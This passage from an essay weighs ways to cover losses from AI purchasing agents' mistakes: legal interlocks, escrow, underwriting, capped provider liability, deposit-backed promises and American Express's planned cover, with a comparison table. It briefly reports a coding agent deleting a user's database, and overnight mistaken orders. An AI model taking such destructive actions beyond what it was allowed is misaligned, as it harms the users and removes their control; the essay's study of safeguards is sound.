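The legal interlock would probably allow the flight, because the date and price are within the rules. Blycha and colleagues concede that "a matter the clauses omit is left unconstrained by them". They would add an AI evaluator that applies standards written in ordinary language and sends doubtful cases to a person. A clause requiring "a journey that an ordinary passenger can complete" might catch the connection. Writing that clause is easier than anticipating every way a journey can fail, but the evaluator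 still needs information about the customs queue. After one missed flight, the owner can also add a minimum connection time to protect later passengers.

The two proposals work better together. The owner could write a clause that lets the delegate buy tickets without asking only if they are refundable, and the interlock could enforce it. He would then have to check each booking before the refund deadline, but he wouldn't have to list every possible mistake beforehand.

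Goodwin raises the same choice for companies that provide purchasing agents. A provider could assume that a purchase is authorised if it meets the main conditions, such as whether the ticket is refundable, or it could make the user read the merchant's terms each time. Goodwin thinks the second approach reduces the risk more but makes the product less attractive. A provider that adopts it may lose customers if its competitors don't.

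### Holding the money until delivery

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) describe a version for delegates that pay in stablecoins. They work for XDC AI, which would operate it.

The seller reserves the stock and quotes a price that expires after a short time. If the delegate accepts, the money moves into a program on a blockchain. The seller then has to ship the goods or issue the ticket before a deadline. The operator releases the money to the seller if it meets the deadline, and otherwise the buyer gets the money back. The seller's deadline comes before the buyer can reclaim the money, by less than five minutes in the planned system, so that no seller ships goods and then finds the payment gone.

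The owner can review the purchase with no money committed only before the delegate accepts the quote. After that, he can't take the money back himself until the escrow period ends, and after delivery he depends on the seller's refund rules. Mohammadkhani and colleagues expect sellers to hold appointments for minutes, stock for hours and travel bookings for hours or days. An owner who sleeps for eight hours would miss many of those deadlines. Approval requests in AESP last 30 minutes by default, and even that may be longer than a seller holds an appointment. Wang leaves escrow to a separate system, so somebody would have to match the escrow deadline to the approval deadline.

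Escrow would not have saved the shop from the overnight orders, because the sellers would have delivered the card and earned their money. It would help if a seller took the payment and disappeared. The operator can also hold back part of each seller's takings to cover refunds. If a seller took £10,000 a day and the operator held 10% of it for 30 days, the operator would be holding £30,000 at any time. Borrowing that sum at 8% would cost the seller £2,400 a year, less than 0.1% of its sales. Mohammadkhani and colleagues have not yet measured a working system.

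*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes combining escrow with underwriting. An underwriter examines a job before the agent starts, then refuses it or offers cover for a premium, sometimes also requiring a deposit from the business that runs the agent. The parties can cancel before the system releases the customer's money to the agent. The underwriter may prevent a loss by refusing a bad job, but paying a claim only transfers the loss after it has happened.

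### When the provider or an insurer pays

The company that provides the delegate seems a natural party to bear the cost of its mistakes, since it can improve the software, but its contract may limit its liability. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) report in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. If the print shop paid £100 a month under such a cap, it could recover at most £1,200 of a £250,000 loss, and only if it had a valid claim. After the coding agent deleted the database, the chief executive of the company behind the agent publicly promised the user a refund, but as a goodwill gesture.

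Hua and colleagues propose that providers instead deposit money to back specific promises. A provider might promise that its agent will pay only approved merchants or stay below a total spending limit. A user who thinks the agent violated a promise files a claim with his own deposit, and an independent verifier checks the agent's records. If the records show a violation, or the provider fails to produce them within three days, the user receives a fixed payment.

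The scheme works poorly for thousands of small mistakes. A user can receive only one payment for each promise in each session, so 5,000 wrong orders in one night might pay no more than one. If many users claim at once, later claims wait until the provider adds money. The owner also has to notice the mistake himself. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% when the agents kept better-structured records. It can check only precise rules, so the owner would be paid nothing for the flight unless the provider had promised a minimum connection time.

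American Express has announced broader cover. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company would protect customers from mistaken purchases by registered AI agents. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026), the cover would apply to its US credit cards and include the full price and other reasonable charges. The agent must have sent American Express a record of what the customer approved, and the purchase must differ from that record. The customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. In May the company still described the protection as for "the future" and reserved the right to change the terms.

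An owner whose delegate bought card instead of ink would have a good claim under those terms if his payment card and delegate qualified. He probably couldn't claim for the flight, because it matches the date and price he approved. Asking for the "best" flight might not help either, because American Express gives "best" as an example of an intention it may be unable to verify.

| Substitute | Effect on the loss | Who pays | The one-hour connection |
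|---|---|---|---|
| Action envelope | Prevents it if the owner refuses or cancels in time | The owner, through higher prices or missed purchases | He can refuse the ticket or get a refund |
| Legal interlock | Prevents it if a clause covers the mistake | The parties that write and run the rules | Allowed, unless a clause requires a workable journey |
| Escrow | Prevents payment for goods that never arrive | The seller, which waits for its money | The airline issues the ticket and gets paid |
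| Refundable terms | Move it to the seller, or prevent most of it if the seller can resell | The seller, then its customers through prices | Refund if he cancels in time |
| Capped provider liability | Moves a small part to the provider | Mostly the owner | Depends on what a court thinks he authorised |
| Hua and colleagues' deposits | Move a fixed sum to the provider | The provider | No payment without a specific promise |
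| American Express' planned cover | Moves it to American Express | American Express | Probably not covered |

Shifting a loss to someone else can also make it more likely. Suppose an insurer covers the harm in the folding machine example for a flat premium, whether or not the owner reviews the purchase. Before subtracting the premium, a shop that rushes alone gets 10 instead of 8. Each shop expects 5 if both rush, the same as if both wait, so they no longer gain by both waiting. The insurer expects to pay out 2 for every machine. If it instead charges 2 for each unreviewed purchase, the payoffs return to their original values and both shops still rush.

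An insurer could reduce the harm itself by requiring a spending limit or refundable terms as a condition of cover, whereas American Express's conditions mainly help it establish afterwards what the customer approved. A provider that has to pay for its agent's mistakes also has a reason to prevent them, but capping its liability at twelve months' fees makes that reason much weaker.
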